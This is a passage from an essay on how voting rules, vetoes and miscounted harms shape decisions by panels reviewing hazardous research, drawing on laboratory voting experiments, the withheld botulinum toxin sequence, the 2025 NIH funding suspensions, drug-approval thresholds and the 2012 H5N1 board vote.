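Coughlan's other change, letting jurors communicate before voting, is more relevant. If reviewers share the same goals, they can reveal their signals and all vote for whatever the combined evidence supports, in which case the voting rule makes no difference. Five reviewers with vetoes would release a finding whenever at least three of their signals were reassuring, and would make each error about 6% of the time, just as a majority panel does.

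Reviewers may not report their signals honestly when they disagree about how harmful each error is. Suppose four of the five think both errors are equally harmful, while the fifth uses a harm ratio of 10 and holds a veto. Three reassuring signals and two worrying ones make the finding four times as likely to be safe as hazardous, which is enough for the four to support release but not for the fifth. The veto then gives any of the four who has a worrying signal a reason to claim it was reassuring, because four reassuring signals would persuade all five reviewers to release the finding.

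A veto can also make some reviewers more honest. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) pointed out in *Get Rid of Unanimity* that someone who opposes a proposal in all circumstances doesn't need to mislead colleagues if he can block it himself. Under majority rule he has to persuade them, so he has a reason to exaggerate the evidence against the proposal.

People may not reason in the way the theory requires. A worried reviewer must imagine that all her colleagues have approved, which she cannot observe, and then work out how many of them approved against their own signals. People may also have motives the model leaves out. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, reported that Feddersen was extending his work to ethically minded voters and to the incentives voting rules give people to talk. Feddersen told Chen that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had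 thought.

### How people vote when approval must be unanimous

Laboratory experiments have tested the theory with coloured balls in place of evidence, so the researchers know the right answer. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, compared groups of three and six under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. Individuals behaved roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted, but the groups' decisions matched the predictions less closely.

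A larger experiment suggests where the mismatch comes from. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), 864 students in Bonn voted in groups of nine for 50 rounds. In each round, a computer chose a Blue jar or a Red jar at random and privately showed each student one ball from it. In the main version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's color. The students then voted, without discussion, on which jar the computer had chosen, and everyone in the group earned ten times as much if the group's decision was right. Under the unanimity rule, the group chose Blue only if all nine members voted for it, so Blue corresponds to releasing a finding and Red to withholding it.

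In the second half of the experiment, groups made the wrong decision 38.3% of the time under unanimity and 12.3% of the time under majority rule. The theory predicted 34.0% and 9.9%. If every student had voted for the colour of their ball, groups would have been wrong 48.0% of the time under unanimity, so some students voted strategically, and this reduced errors.

Students who saw a red ball blocked Blue 47% of the time, compared with the 23% predicted in equilibrium. Their behavior varied widely, with 31% of the students always blocking when they saw a red ball and 41% never doing so. Bouton and colleagues suggested that some students may have voted straightforwardly while others tried to compensate for them. Under unanimity, voters can compensate only to a limited extent, because nobody can cancel out a colleague's objection.

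The extra objections made groups less likely to choose Blue wrongly but more likely to reject it wrongly. At the predicted voting rates, a group facing the Red jar would have chosen Blue about 20% of the time. In the experiment, groups with more red balls than blue ones almost never chose Blue. But when five of the nine balls were blue, groups correctly chose Blue only 4% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of more than 30%.

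The experiment gives little support to the fear that a veto will lead a review panel to release more hazardous findings. It strongly supports the theory's other prediction, that a veto will block more good proposals, because the groups blocked even more of them than strategic voters would have. Students guessing the colour of a jar are very different from scientists judging a pathogen, and both errors carried the same penalty for the students. But if reviewers who fear a catastrophe are at least as ready to object as the students were, the pattern should be at least as strong.

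### Discussion under different rules

Review panels normally talk before they vote. In 2011, Goeree and Yariv found that free discussion largely removed the differences between voting rules in the laboratory, because groups kept talking until they agreed. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022) studied what happens when discussion is costly in *The Value of Consensus*.

Puca and colleagues compared majority rule with two kinds of unanimity in groups of five, which had to decide whether a box contained mostly red or mostly blue balls. Each member drew one ball from the box and could then vote to open an online chat. The chat was free for some groups, while others paid 20 or 60 units a minute. A correct decision earned each member 100 units. Under "consensus unanimity", all five had to agree on a colour, and a group that failed to agree earned almost nothing. Under "veto unanimity", red needed all five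 votes and otherwise the decision was blue, as on a review panel with a veto rule.

When chat was free, groups talked a lot. They made similarly good decisions under majority rule and consensus unanimity, and slightly worse ones under veto unanimity. When chat was costly, groups under majority rule and veto unanimity chose to talk significantly less often, but only one of the 640 groups under consensus unanimity chose not to talk. Consensus groups also made the best decisions, followed by majority groups and then veto groups.

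In half the rounds, one member drew three balls instead of one and so had better information than the others. Groups with such an expert talked more, but made better decisions only under majority rule and consensus unanimity. This suggests that a panel that combines a veto rule with one well-informed specialist may not make good use of what the specialist knows.

The experiment probably overstates how much a veto discourages discussion on a real panel, because Puca and colleagues applied each voting rule to the chat as well as to the decision. Under veto unanimity, all five members had to agree to start talking, and any one could end the conversation. Under consensus unanimity, any one member could start it, and all five had to agree to stop. A real review panel can schedule a meeting whatever its voting rule. The more general lesson is that members talk when they need one another's agreement,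 and a reviewer with a veto can get a refusal without persuading anyone.

Mock trials provide evidence from richer cases. *Informing reform*, a study of legal professionals' views on Scots law, describes an experiment in which Ormston and colleagues showed mock jurors videos of a rape or assault case. Jurors were more likely to favour a guilty verdict under a simple-majority rule than under unanimity, but the difference was significant only after they deliberated. Juries that had to be unanimous also deliberated for longer. The voting rule therefore seems to have affected jurors' opinions through the discussion. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that discussion makes the rule irrelevant. However, the theory requires voters to share the same goals, and jurors who disagree about how much doubt is reasonable do not share them in the required sense. Nobody could score the verdicts as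 right or wrong, so the experiment does not show which rule was more accurate.

Being the last holdout may also create pressure to agree. A juror might convict simply to avoid a hung jury, but only if her vote would complete a verdict. On a review panel where a split vote means refusal, a lone objector's vote also produces a decision, so this pressure should be weaker. It could return if her colleagues don't treat the refusal as final and keep asking her to reconsider.

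When members want different things, a veto also gives its holder bargaining power. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, found that committees in which a member held a veto took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without. Members without a veto were substantially more willing to compromise than veto holders. The experiment concerned bargaining, so it provides little evidence about honest disagreement over a hazard. It is more relevant to a negotiation over which parts of a paper to remove, where a reviewer who can block publication has less need to give way.

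### Majority rule with a separate veto

Under an ordinary veto rule, a reviewer with a mild doubt must either approve, which hides the doubt, or object, which blocks the proposal. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton and colleagues proposed giving each member three options, "yes", "no" and "veto". The group adopts a proposal if a majority votes yes and nobody uses a veto. A "no" counts against the proposal but cannot block it alone.

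The best way to use the extra option depends on how strong the evidence is. When the majority should decide, as on the panel of five with equal harms, reviewers with worrying signals vote no, nobody vetoes, and the panel makes each error about 6% of the time. If the harm ratio were above 64, a single worrying signal would be enough reason to withhold the finding, so reviewers with such signals would veto and the panel would decide as a straightforward veto panel does. The institution does not have to know in advance which case applies.

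Bouton and colleagues proved that, when members share the same goals, the best equilibrium under this rule is at least as good as the best under either majority rule or unanimity. The proof relies on McLennan's 1998 result that the voting strategy with the best expected outcome for such a group is also an equilibrium. Members who have all three options can do anything members can do under the other two rules, so their best strategy cannot be worse. The proof does not guarantee that a group will find that strategy. If nobody ever votes no, one member's "no" has the same effect as a "yes", and the panel can get stuck behaving as if it had only an ordinary veto.

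The Bonn experiment also tested this rule. Besides the version with 70% accurate balls, it had one in which a single red ball was decisive. In that version, 99% of the balls in the Blue jar were blue and 30% of those in the Red jar were red. A red ball was therefore 30 times as likely to come from the Red jar as from the Blue jar, while eight blue balls together favoured the Blue jar by only 16 to 1. The red ball resembles an objection from a specialist who rarely objects. The table shows how often groups made the wrong decision.

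| Voting rule | Both colours equally informative | One red ball decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a separate veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |

Each of the simpler rules did badly in one version, while majority rule with a separate veto did well in both. The veto rule's results did not differ significantly from those of majority rule in the first version or unanimity in the second. Students generally used the veto sensibly. Of those who saw a red ball, 2.3% vetoed when the colours were equally informative and 84.4% did when a red ball was decisive.

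Occasional mistaken vetoes still did some damage. In the first version, 0.5% of students with a blue ball and 2.3% of those with a red one used their veto. If those vetoes had been spread evenly, about 9% of groups facing the Blue jar would have had at least one, enough to make the decision wrong. A larger panel would have this problem more often.

The wording on the ballot strongly affected how people voted. Some groups used a rule that counted votes in the same way but called the three options "blue", "abstain" and "red". A red vote was a veto, and an abstention counted as an ordinary "no". When both colours were equally informative, 27.6% of students with a red ball voted red, and the groups made mistakes 36.3% of the time, nearly as often as under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues thought that such labels would not mislead experienced diplomats but might mislead less practised committees.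 A review form that offers "approve", "abstain" and "object", and treats one objection as a block, could easily lead reviewers with ordinary doubts to veto. The form should use the most natural word for disagreement for the vote that does not block, and give the veto a name that nobody would choose by accident.

International bodies use both unanimity and majority rule with a veto. According to Bouton and colleagues, NATO decides by unanimity, while members of the United Nations Security Council can dissent without vetoing, an option whose absence caused intense debate in the Council's early years. The European Union has an arrangement similar to the Council's for foreign and security policy. Bouton and colleagues argue that bodies that now require unanimity would do better to adopt majority rule with a separate veto, because it protects minorities equally well and makes better use of what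 members know.

An alliance may want to let a member block a decision that would harm that member's own interests. This protection is less attractive on a review panel, where reviewers are supposed to judge the common good. Majority rule with a separate veto corrects for honest reviewers with weak evidence, but one member who objects to everything can still block every release.

### Acting alone and the fear of responsibility

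The ball-and-jar experiments leave out the feelings that come with causing a disaster. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied people who could each make a risky event happen without anyone else's agreement. Their example is the horsepox genome, which a single team synthesised and published although other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. Others were economic games with members of the public. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it.

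People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. This is the mistake behind the unilateralist's curse. But people also disliked the thought of being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to act even when acting seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. The fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

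Lewis and colleagues studied people who make something happen, whereas a veto stops something from happening. The two cases are mathematically equivalent, so people who can block will veto too often if they also rely too heavily on their own information. The results from Bonn are consistent with this: under unanimity, students with a red ball blocked about twice as often as they should have.

The fear of responsibility is harder to apply to reviewers. Under unanimity, when a red ball was decisive, about one in ten of the Bonn students who saw one failed to block. Bouton and colleagues suggested that these students may have been averse to settling the outcome alone. A reviewer who feels the same way might hold back a justified veto.

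Reviewers on a panel that handles hazardous findings may expect more blame for a harmful release than for a lost benefit, and fear of that blame may push them towards blocking. If so, the reluctance to act alone that sometimes held back Lewis and colleagues' participants would do much less to prevent a veto.

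## What wrongful suppression costs and why it is undercounted

Reviewers who fear blame for a harmful release also need to know how much harm a refusal would do. If a panel underestimates the harm of suppression, it overestimates the harm ratio and chooses too strict a rule. Suppression is hard to study because outsiders seldom learn what they missed. In a 2013 case, however, other scientists eventually obtained the material and tested the reason for withholding it.

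### The botulinum sequence

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. The US government stockpiles antitoxins against it in case of an attack. In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health, led by Stephen Arnon, reported the first new type of the toxin in more than 40 years, found in a sample from a sick baby. In their tests, none of the existing antitoxins worked against it. They published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but left out the genetic sequence, so that nobody could use it to make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed. The journal normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database, but it made an exception, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

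The authors proposed omitting the sequence. An editorial in the journal said government agencies had approved publication on those terms, but Korch (2014) denied this on behalf of the federal health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. Officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve or refuse them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The decision therefore belonged to the authors and editors. One of the journal's outside reviewers objected that without the sequence the paper would have little value for medicine or biodefence. The reviewer still thought immediate release too risky, and would have held back the whole paper for a year or two until countermeasures existed.

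Arnon also kept the sequence and the bacterial strain from other laboratories. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) traced the requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011. In May 2012, Arnon met officials from several agencies, and all of them asked for it, according to Leonard Smith of the US Army's infectious-disease institute. They wanted to test whether stockpiled treatments and experimental vaccines would work. By September, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) official was writing to Arnon that he had run out of ways to persuade him. The CDC received the strain in January 2014, at least two years after first asking.

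University researchers had no more success. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School repeatedly asked for the sequence, and said Arnon told him to search the web for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel thought even part of the sequence would have improved diagnosis, because laboratory tests could not otherwise identify patients poisoned by this toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, could not get the strain or the sequence either. He wrote to the journal that nobody could properly assess the claim of a new type without them. The editors answered that they had expected the authors to share both with reputable scientists.

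Within a year of receiving the strain, the CDC had found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked. GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (December 2014) reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. The full study, published in June 2015, confirmed the antitoxin result in mice and nerve cell cultures. According to CIDRAP, its first author, Susan Maslanka, guessed that the Californian team had used an older and possibly weaker antitoxin. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers. Paul Keim, a former chair of the government's biosecurity advisory board, wrote that scientists had to sequence the genome again to make it available.

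In 2013 the authors believed they had found an extremely potent poison with no treatment, and given that belief, leaving the sequence out of the journal was defensible. Keim praised them for warning the public while removing the information an attacker would need. Keeping the strain from government laboratories is much harder to defend, because those laboratories could have tested the belief. Until they had the strain, nobody outside California could discover the mistake that made secrecy look necessary.

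### The parts of each cost

Wrongful suppression usually does the most harm by delaying protection. If a vaccine would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, holding it up for six months results in about 500 preventable deaths, which a panel cannot undo by reversing its refusal later. Delaying diagnostic tests and surveillance does similar harm, since a public-health laboratory cannot look for something it does not know how to recognise.

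Suppression also makes errors harder to detect. Scientists find many mistakes by trying to repeat or extend one another's work, and they cannot do this with a finding they have not seen. In the botulinum case, officials spent more than a year worrying about a nonexistent gap in the country's defences.

Other groups may unknowingly repeat suppressed work. This wastes money, as when scientists had to sequence the botulinum genome again. It can also be dangerous, because each repetition carries the same risk of an accident as the original experiment.

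Finally, researchers may leave a field that they expect reviewers to obstruct. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports a three-year pause in American government funding for certain "gain-of-function" studies, which alter pathogens in ways that can make them more harmful or transmissible. Many junior researchers' contracts last no longer than that. People who find other work during a pause may not come back, and the field then loses their skills as well as the paused experiments. This can happen without any single refusal causing it. In 2013 David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, approved of the botulinum authors' approach but warned that research in general would suffer if scientists withheld data casually, arbitrarily or often.

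A wrongful release can lead to a deliberate attack, or to an accident in a less careful laboratory that tries to repeat the work. Governments may have to pay for emergency countermeasures. The resulting scandal can also provoke restrictions on harmless research, so one wrongful release may cause many wrongful suppressions.

### A worked estimate

To estimate the harm ratio, a panel can list the consequences of a typical mistake of each kind, multiply the chance of each consequence by its size, and add up the results. All the numbers in this table are invented. The unit is deaths, with money converted at $10 million per death.

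| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withholding a safe finding** | | | |
| A vaccine or treatment arrives late | 10% | 150 | 15 |
| Diagnosis and surveillance suffer | 20% | 25 | 5 |
| A mistake goes uncorrected | 5% | 40 | 2 |
| Researchers leave the field | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Other groups repeat the work | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Secrecy prevents some misuse | 0.1% | 5,000 | −5 |
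| *Net harm* | | | *20* |
| **Releasing a hazardous finding** | | | |
| Someone carries out an attack | 5% | 4,000 | 200 |
| A laboratory repeating the work has an accident | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Governments pay for emergency measures | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| A backlash stops useful research | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| The finding also does some good | 100% | −25 | −25 |
| *Net harm* | | | *200* |

The harm ratio is 200/20, or 10. At that ratio, the panel of nine described earlier, where one finding in ten is hazardous, should use majority rule.

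A panel with no vaccine developers could easily overlook the delayed vaccine. Suppression would then appear to cause 5 deaths instead of 20, and the ratio would appear to be 40 instead of 10. At that ratio the panel should block a finding after four objections instead of five, which raises the share of safe findings it wrongly blocks from 2.0% to 8.6%. Because the true ratio is still 10, the change roughly doubles the total harm the panel does.

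The 5% chance of an attack combines several guesses. It could be the product of a 50% chance that the attackers would not have found the information elsewhere, a 20% chance that someone capable of using it tries, and a 50% chance that defences fail. If the first guess were 10% instead, the chance of an attack would fall to 1% and the harm ratio to 2. If a panel writes down each guess, its members can at least see which one they disagree about.

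### Adding a catastrophe

The worst attack in this table kills only 4,000 people, but in biosecurity one very bad release could outweigh a great many suppressions. The next table adds a small chance that releasing a typical hazardous finding leads to a pandemic that kills 10 million people. These numbers are invented too.

| Chance of the pandemic | Expected deaths added | Harm ratio | Best blocking threshold for the panel of nine |
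|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 510 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 5,010 | 3 |

The objection is right that a rare catastrophe can dominate the calculation. Even at a chance of 1 in 10,000, the pandemic accounts for five-sixths of the expected harm of release. Nobody can measure such a chance directly, so reasonable people may disagree about the ratio by a factor of 100 or more.

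The threshold changes much less than the ratio. With the other numbers unchanged, giving each of the nine reviewers a veto is the best rule only if the release has at least about a 29% chance of causing that pandemic. If the pandemic would kill a billion people, a chance of about 0.3% is enough. A few findings might meet that standard, which supports special treatment for those findings but not a veto on everything a panel reviews. The botulinum sequence was a poor candidate because botulism, unlike influenza, does not spread from person to person.

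Suppression can also lead to catastrophic losses, because some safe findings would help people fight a natural pandemic. If a typical safe finding has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing 100,000 deaths in such a pandemic, the expected harm of suppressing it rises from 20 deaths to 120. With a 1-in-10,000 chance that a hazardous release causes a pandemic, the harm ratio then falls from 60 back to 10. Counting only the catastrophes that release could cause therefore exaggerates the case for secrecy.

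The American policy of July 2026 rules out some research "in any circumstance", but the American Society for Microbiology warned that prohibition would itself make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

The worked estimate assumes that a panel can tell how much a finding would help each side. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what that depends on in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They were responding to a dispute over OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating program. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the company that can fix them.

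Publishing software flaws often helps defenders. Programmers can write a fix within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers can install it automatically. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Publishing how to enrich uranium helps people build nuclear weapons but does almost nothing to help protect a city against them. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so publishing a way to make one would also favour attackers.

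The following features, adapted from their framework, affect which side gains more.

| Question about the finding | Favours release | Favours withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it without publication? | Probably | Probably not |
| Could defenders get it without publication? | Probably not | They already have it |
| How much more would an attacker need? | Rare skills and equipment | Very little |
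| Is there an effective defence? | Yes, or researchers could soon develop one | None in prospect |
| How easily can the defence spread? | Automatically | Many people must change equipment or habits |

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what researchers release, since people need less skill to use a working tool than a theoretical paper.

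They rejected the common argument for release that someone else will soon publish the same result. If every researcher reasons this way, everyone publishes. They suggested that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sound advice for setting a common policy, but a panel acting alone must still consider that its refusal may achieve little if other groups are about to publish.

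Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop relying on familiar voices. Detection does not always solve the problem. Grover's developers released the program, which wrote fake news articles, partly so that others could build defences. But when they used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, so an attacker with access to the detector could use it to choose what to publish.

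The later debate over releasing AI models openly has followed similar lines. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits for some very capable models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied to such concerns by asking how much risk open models add to existing technology, and found that there was not yet enough research to tell.

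In the botulinum case, most of the features in the table favoured sharing, at least with defenders. The CDC needed the strain to test its antitoxin, and Rummel needed the sequence for diagnosis. He also doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a dangerous weapon. The main argument for secrecy was that no defence existed, which turned out to be false. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security, so even when attackers would gain more than defenders, the wider benefits of a finding may justify publishing it.

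### The pathogen projects suspended in 2025

Scientists in the botulinum case withheld a result they already had, but in 2025 the NIH, which funds much of the medical research in the United States, stopped projects before they produced results. An executive order of 5 May told federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House revised its policy. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) explained to researchers on 18 June how the agency would carry out the order.

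By late July, the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them concerning tuberculosis, according to a count by Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist research organisation that works on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C. In a letter, Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

NIH staff had judged some of the suspended projects to be safe. Treatment Action Group cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli overruled agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list. The NIH said in a statement, reposted as OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that the director's office had asked staff at the infectious-disease institute for every project that could potentially meet the definition. It said the staff then "inappropriately" decided which ones did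 and shortened the list, so Memoli ordered them to submit the full list.

The two accounts agree that staff had cleared some projects and that Memoli reversed those decisions, but they disagree about whether staff should have cleared them. The NIH's reading works like a veto rule, because a project that might fall into a broad category is stopped even if an expert judges it safe.

Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards fell under the part of the definition that covers making a pathogen resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Treatment Action Group replied that most of the suspended studies used standard methods to find out how the bacterium already resists antibiotics or the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. The organisation campaigns for this research and is not neutral, but the NIH's own reviewers reportedly agreed with it about nearly a dozen studies.

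The organisation also put the number of tuberculosis deaths in the previous year at 1.3 million, so even a small delay to progress could lead to many deaths. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the suspended studies together had a 1% chance of leading to an advance that would prevent 1% of those deaths. Delaying them by one year would then result in an expected 130 additional deaths. The suspensions would still be worthwhile if they prevented a large enough risk, but even a temporary pause on that many studies can do harm.

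The NIH called the pause temporary and said final decisions on the projects would follow the new policy. The White House did not issue that policy until July 2026, and CIDRAP reported that it would take effect in mid-November. A project that waited for it would have been paused for more than a year. Researchers cannot always recover the work when funding is restored. Those who lost other NIH grants in 2025 also lost biological samples, study participants and key staff, according to an Axios report cited by the university association AAU.

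The clearest case of restoration is a separate programme, a network of centres for research on emerging infectious diseases. The NIH shut it down in 2025 as unsafe, and Congress then required the agency to spend $18.2 million on such centres, according to *Congress Forces NIH to Reverse Policy* in The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter hostile to the programme. The NIH revived the network in 2026 but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, which had been part of its surveillance work. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reported that researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's mission.

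### Who gets the blame

If someone uses a published finding to kill people, investigators can identify the victims and trace their deaths to the official or editor who approved publication. If a patient dies because suppressing a finding prevented a test from being developed, the harm is just as great, but the family has no reason to suspect that a review panel was involved, and the panel's members usually do not know either.

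Smith, who described himself as a friend of Arnon, told NPR that Arnon "didn't want to be accused of putting information out there" that might later harm the country. Nobody seems to have expected a similar accusation over a missing diagnostic test. When the papers appeared in October 2013, a deputy editor of the journal told CIDRAP that he saw no negative effects of the secrecy beyond the delayed release of the sequence. By then, the CDC had been waiting for the strain since 2011. After the stockpiled antitoxin proved effective, the California department defended its caution by saying there had been no immediate threat, which did not address the charge that it had waited too long.

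Fear of blame can make a reviewer object to many more safe findings. At a true harm ratio of 10, a single reviewer from the panel of nine who objects whenever release has the greater expected harm will object to about 22% of safe findings. If the reviewer expects ten times as much blame per unit of harm from release as from suppression, and votes to avoid blame, they act as if the ratio were 100 and object to about 72%. This can happen without selfishness, because people also judge harms they can picture to be more likely than harms they cannot.

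The NIH suspensions did attract public blame. Memoli was a named official, and the researchers who lost money knew what he had taken from them. ASM, the microbiologists' society, led a letter protesting that the suspensions hampered work on treatments and diagnostics. People notice suppression when it takes away something they already have. When a laboratory never publishes a finding, no similar group protests, and the patients who might have benefited are even less likely to object. The harm is therefore most likely to go uncounted when a panel blocks a result that only its authors know about.

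Authors have an incentive to publish, because scientists build careers on publications. On a panel dominated by people who share an author's interests, credit for publishing may outweigh fear of blame. The incentive to suppress is strongest for officials and outside reviewers who gain nothing from a successful paper.

### What drug regulation adds

Drug regulators face the same two errors, but they have better data. The FDA can approve a drug that does not work, leaving patients to pay for it and suffer its side effects, or reject one that does, leaving patients without treatment. The agency limits the first error by requiring strong evidence from clinical trials. In the usual design, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. A stricter limit would let through fewer ineffective drugs but reject more effective ones, unless the company also ran a larger trial.

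Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimated what limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug would do the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They used data on the death and disability each disease causes to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against that of rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best limit was roughly 25%, ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less often fatal, it was a little over 1%, so the usual limit was too lenient.

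Their results show that one fixed limit is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, not that regulators are too cautious in general. A veto rule that covers every finding has a similar defect, because it treats a minor result about a treatable disease like a finding that might cause a pandemic.

*Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) proposes letting the limit on false positives vary between trials while controlling the expected number overall. It also warns that companies might respond by changing which trials they run. Regulators have begun to accept some flexibility in methods. In its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with earlier evidence, the FDA asks in return for more thorough testing of the trial's design in advance, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods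 in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026).

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) notes that the cost of a trial already discourages companies from testing drugs they expect to fail. The paper assumes that the final stage of testing costs $50 million. If an ineffective drug has a 0.5% chance of passing, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose money on average unless approval were worth more than $10 billion. For one of the situations it considers, the paper concludes that the FDA should loosen its standard. The argument does not carry over well to hazardous findings, because authors pay little to submit a paper and may gain from publishing it even if it is dangerous. A review panel therefore cannot count on them to hold back the most dangerous papers.

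A more serious weakness of the comparison is that nobody can withdraw a published finding, whereas a regulator can withdraw a bad drug. The direct harm from a bad drug also falls mainly on the people who took it, while a pandemic would harm people who had never heard of the research. Isakov and colleagues could calculate their limits from records of how many people each disease kills, but a review panel has to guess the chance of a misuse that may never have happened before. These differences can justify a much stricter rule than any in drug regulation for findings with a real chance of causing a pandemic, but they do little to justify one for a tuberculosis study that the agency's own experts considered safe.

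## The H5N1 influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

In March 2012, 18 members of a board advising the US government voted 12 to 6 that a journal should publish a study of H5N1 bird flu. The board published the count and each side's reasons, and several members later discussed the decision in public, so this is the best-documented case of a panel voting on a hazardous finding. The same vote would release the paper under a majority rule and block it under a veto rule.

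### The board and the two papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) grew out of the anthrax letters of 2001, and its first members took office in 2005. They came from biology, medicine, national security and law, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of an investigation by the journal *Nature*. The board could only give advice and, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, had no legal authority to stop the papers or require changes. Both journals still held the papers back because of its advice.

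Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo submitted the other to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with known infections had died. Each group had made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The finding gave health officials a reason to prepare, but the details might have helped someone make such a virus deliberately.

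The NIH had funded both studies and also managed the board. The board had handled a similar case in 2005, when it recommended full publication of two papers on reviving the 1918 influenza virus. Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the board's acting chair in 2012, told *Nature* that he had some regrets about that decision and wished the board had taken longer over it.

### The recommendation to remove the details

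Eight board members began reading the H5N1 manuscripts in October 2011, and the rest of the board soon joined them. Over five and a half weeks, they exchanged hundreds of emails and held more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December.

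The vote was unanimous. In a January 2012 statement, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members wrote that they all agreed the journals should greatly limit the experimental details. Sources differ on how many members voted. Scientific American put the voting membership at 22, the same number who signed the statement, while Holtcamp (2012) wrote in *One Study, Two Paths* that all 23 members voted to remove the details.

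The reviewers did not all agree at the start. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, was very uncomfortable with removing information, but he concluded from the evidence that the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher, stressed that nobody could take the papers back after publication. Keim expected the details to get out eventually. He told reporters he hoped the delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011).

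This unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. If 22 reviewers each had an independent 80% chance of objecting to a hazardous finding, all 22 would object less than 1% of the time, so the board's agreement probably came in large part from shared evidence and weeks of discussion. Partial release was also a compromise acceptable both to members who feared misuse and to members who disliked secrecy.

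### The Geneva meeting

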